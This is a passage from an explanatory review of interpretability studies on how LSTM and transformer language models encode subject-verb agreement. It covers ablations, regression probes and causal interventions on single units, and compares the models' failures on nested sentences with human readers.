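Their target was syntactic tree depth, the number of phrases open at each word. For "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the targets are 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 2, 3, 4. The depth drops from 6 to 2 at "are", where the long subject ends. Depth usually grows with position in the sentence, so a classifier could succeed by counting words. To prevent this, they sampled words evenly from every combination of positions 7 to 12 and depths 3 to 8, which gave 4,033 words from 1,303 sentences.

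A linear regression on the hidden states explained 85% of the variance in depth on held-out data. Adding word frequency to the regression made almost no difference. The paper reports no score for the same regression on an untrained network or on the current word alone, so part of the 85% may come from cues such as a preposition opening a new phrase.

They therefore used the regression only to suggest candidates. They took the units whose weights were more than three standard deviations from the average and removed them all together. This hurt agreement across a noun more than random ablations of the same size did. The difference was clear for singular subjects with a plural attractor (p < 0.001) and marginal for plural subjects with a singular attractor (p = 0.052).

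The cell state of one of these units, number 1150, consistently rose from the subject to the verb and dropped right after it. This also happened when a relative clause with its own verb came between the two, so the unit was not simply reacting to the next verb.

Finally, they examined the weights from unit 1150 to the gates of the two number units. After scaling every incoming weight by the activity of the unit it came from, they compared it with all the others:

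| Target unit | Weight to forget gate | Weight to input gate |
|---|---|---|
| 776 (plural) | 8.1 standard deviations above average | 16.2 below |
| 988 (singular) | 11.2 above | 7.2 below |

Between the subject and its verb, unit 1150 is positive. It pushes the number units' forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, so they keep their stored values. After the verb, it turns negative and pushes the gates the other way, so the number units can store a new subject's number. The two number units also inhibit each other. The weights between them are positive, but their activity is negative, so an active unit pushes the other's gates towards 0.

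This is unusually detailed evidence of a mechanism, but the last step relies on interpreting the weights. When the first experiment removed unit 1150 by itself, accuracy did not fall to chance, so other inputs must keep the gates at least partly in the right position without it.

### What each method misses

A classifier can find a code that many units share, as the tree-depth regression did, but it cannot test whether the network uses that code. Nor can it test whether the network uses a single unit, such as the one that predicted the scope of a minus in the arithmetic GRU. Removing a unit tests its use directly, but can miss information that the network stores more than once. Suppose units A and B are both +1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one, and the output layer adds them. If either unit is removed, the sum is still +1 or −1, and the network makes no mistakes. A researcher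 who removed one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

Trying every combination of units is not feasible, because 1,300 units form 844,350 pairs and about 118 billion groups of four. Zero can also be a poor replacement value. If a unit normally varies between 4 and 6, setting it to zero gives the rest of the network a value it has never received, which may itself cause the errors.

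De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, addressed both problems by learning which units to change and what values to give them. The changed hidden state is

$$\hat{h} = (1-m)\odot h + m \odot b$$

where $m$ is 1 for the chosen units and 0 for the rest, and $b$ holds the replacement values. Training looks for an $m$ and a $b$ that make the network prefer the other form of the verb, with as few changed units as possible. An extra term penalises changes to the network's other predictions.

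On the same English LSTM, a search for units to change found that changing about three at every word reversed the verb in 99.3% of sentences. The search chose units 776, 79 and 498 in all 25 runs and unit 988 in 44% of them. The single ablations had not singled out units 79 and 498. Ablation finds units that the network needs, while this search finds units that are enough to change the verb.

Changing five units of the hidden state only once, at the subject, reversed 88.8% of verbs. Units 776 and 988 were not among them. That makes sense, because both store the number in their cell states, which the change leaves untouched. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the chosen units start the memory that other units then keep.

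The Italian version of the network shows how much single ablations can miss. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) examined it together with 19 new networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Removing one unit did not reduce accuracy to chance in any of the 20. In the original Italian network, removing the most important unit, 815, reduced accuracy from 94% to 75% for plural subjects with a singular attractor, and from 98% to 95% for singular subjects with a plural attractor. This unit encodes both singular and plural, using negative values for singular and positive values for plural.

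They then ranked the units by their individual effects and removed the top two, the top three and so on. For plural subjects with a singular attractor, average accuracy fell to chance after two removals. It fell to about 10% after more removals, because the damaged networks predicted the singular almost every time. Gender agreement between nouns and adjectives depended on a similarly small set of units, and accuracy was 52% and 56% after three removals. The ranking would still miss A and B in the example above, since neither has an effect alone.

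### Two subjects waiting for their verbs

If so few units carry number over a distance, they can probably hold only one number at a time. In the same study, Lakretz and colleagues turned this into a prediction about sentences with two subjects and two verbs. They used Italian sentences of four kinds, translated here:

| | Second subject next to its verb | Phrase before the second subject's verb |
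|---|---|---|
| One after the other | The son says that the boy loves | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows |
| Nested | The son that the boy observes avoids | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids |

In the upper row, the first subject's verb comes before the second subject, so the number units are free again by then. In the nested sentences, they still hold the number of "son". The short-range units can handle "the boy observes" when there is no extra phrase, but with the phrase, the network cannot reliably store the number of "girl". It should therefore fail on the inner verb, "loves", whenever the two subjects differ in number, but not on the outer verb, "avoids". This prediction is risky because the outer verb is always further from its subject.

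The network behaved as they predicted. It made almost no errors when one subject-verb pair followed the other. In nested sentences, it was better than chance on the outer verb. On the inner verb, it made many errors in the short version and was worse than chance in the long one, usually choosing the form that matched the outer subject. Recordings showed that unit 815 held the outer subject's number until the outer verb.

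The next experiment tested whether people have the same difficulty. Sixty-one Italian psychology students read sentences on a screen, one word every half second, and reported whether each sentence was correct. A third of the 540 sentences had one verb with the wrong number, and failing to notice it counted as an error. Like the network, the students made few errors on the successive sentences. In nested sentences, subjects that differed in number caused more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, which was the main prediction for people.

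The extra phrase made the network much worse on the inner verb but did not significantly increase the students' difficulty. The students also stayed above chance in the hardest case, though only just (p = 0.028). The comparison is a little uneven, because a student who tends to accept sentences will miss more violations, while the network chooses between two forms.

Lakretz and colleagues conclude that the network does not process nesting recursively. They suggest that it may differ from people in degree, since it can handle one long dependency at a time and people can handle two, but not three. The limit probably comes from what the network learned, not from the LSTM architecture, since LSTMs trained on bracket strings can keep track of several open brackets in order.

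### Transformers

Transformers also have trouble with some nested sentences, although they have no cell state that could fill up. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2, a transformer language model from 2019, on both kinds of nested English sentence. The models were nearly perfect on the inner verb in the short version. With three more words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds", all four did worse than chance on that verb when the inner subject was singular and the other two nouns were plural.

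Models with a different kind of memory also fail on the inner verb, so the LSTM's failure there is not, on its own, strong evidence that its small number of long-range units is the cause. The ablations and the recordings are better evidence.

Other studies looked for agreement units inside transformers. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, avoided the problem with zero by giving each neuron a value that it takes on real input. For "The doctor near the cars", they replaced one neuron's activation with the one it has for "The doctors near the cars", and left the rest alone. They measured the ratio

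$$y = \frac{p(\text{wrong verb form})}{p(\text{right verb form})}$$

before and after the change. If $y$ rises from 0.20 to 0.25, the neuron's effect is 0.25/0.20 − 1, or 25%.

In English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish, the effects followed one pattern across the layers when subject and verb were adjacent and another when words separated them. This resembles the short-range and long-range units of the LSTM, although the models' memory works differently. In English, the most important neurons for one sentence structure overlapped with those for others, but hardly at all with neurons that predict common word pairs.

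Unlike Lakretz and colleagues, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) selected units before ablating them in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. In seven language models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, they selected the 1% of units whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical versions of a sentence, separately for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. Setting these units to zero reduced accuracy on new sentences by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 for random units.

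The units for one type of agreement, such as subject-verb agreement, overlapped by 15 to 23% with those for other types. They overlapped by only 6 to 8% with the units for phenomena unrelated to agreement. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar shared more of their subject-verb agreement units.

The ablation effects ranged from 0.76 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.91 in Google's Gemma, where 1% is about 870 units. In the English LSTM, removing one unit could cause a drop of 44 points. Larger transformers may spread agreement over more units, or store it in combinations that no single unit reflects. The selection may also have missed the units that matter most, because it was based on how units react to errors and not on their effect on the model's predictions.
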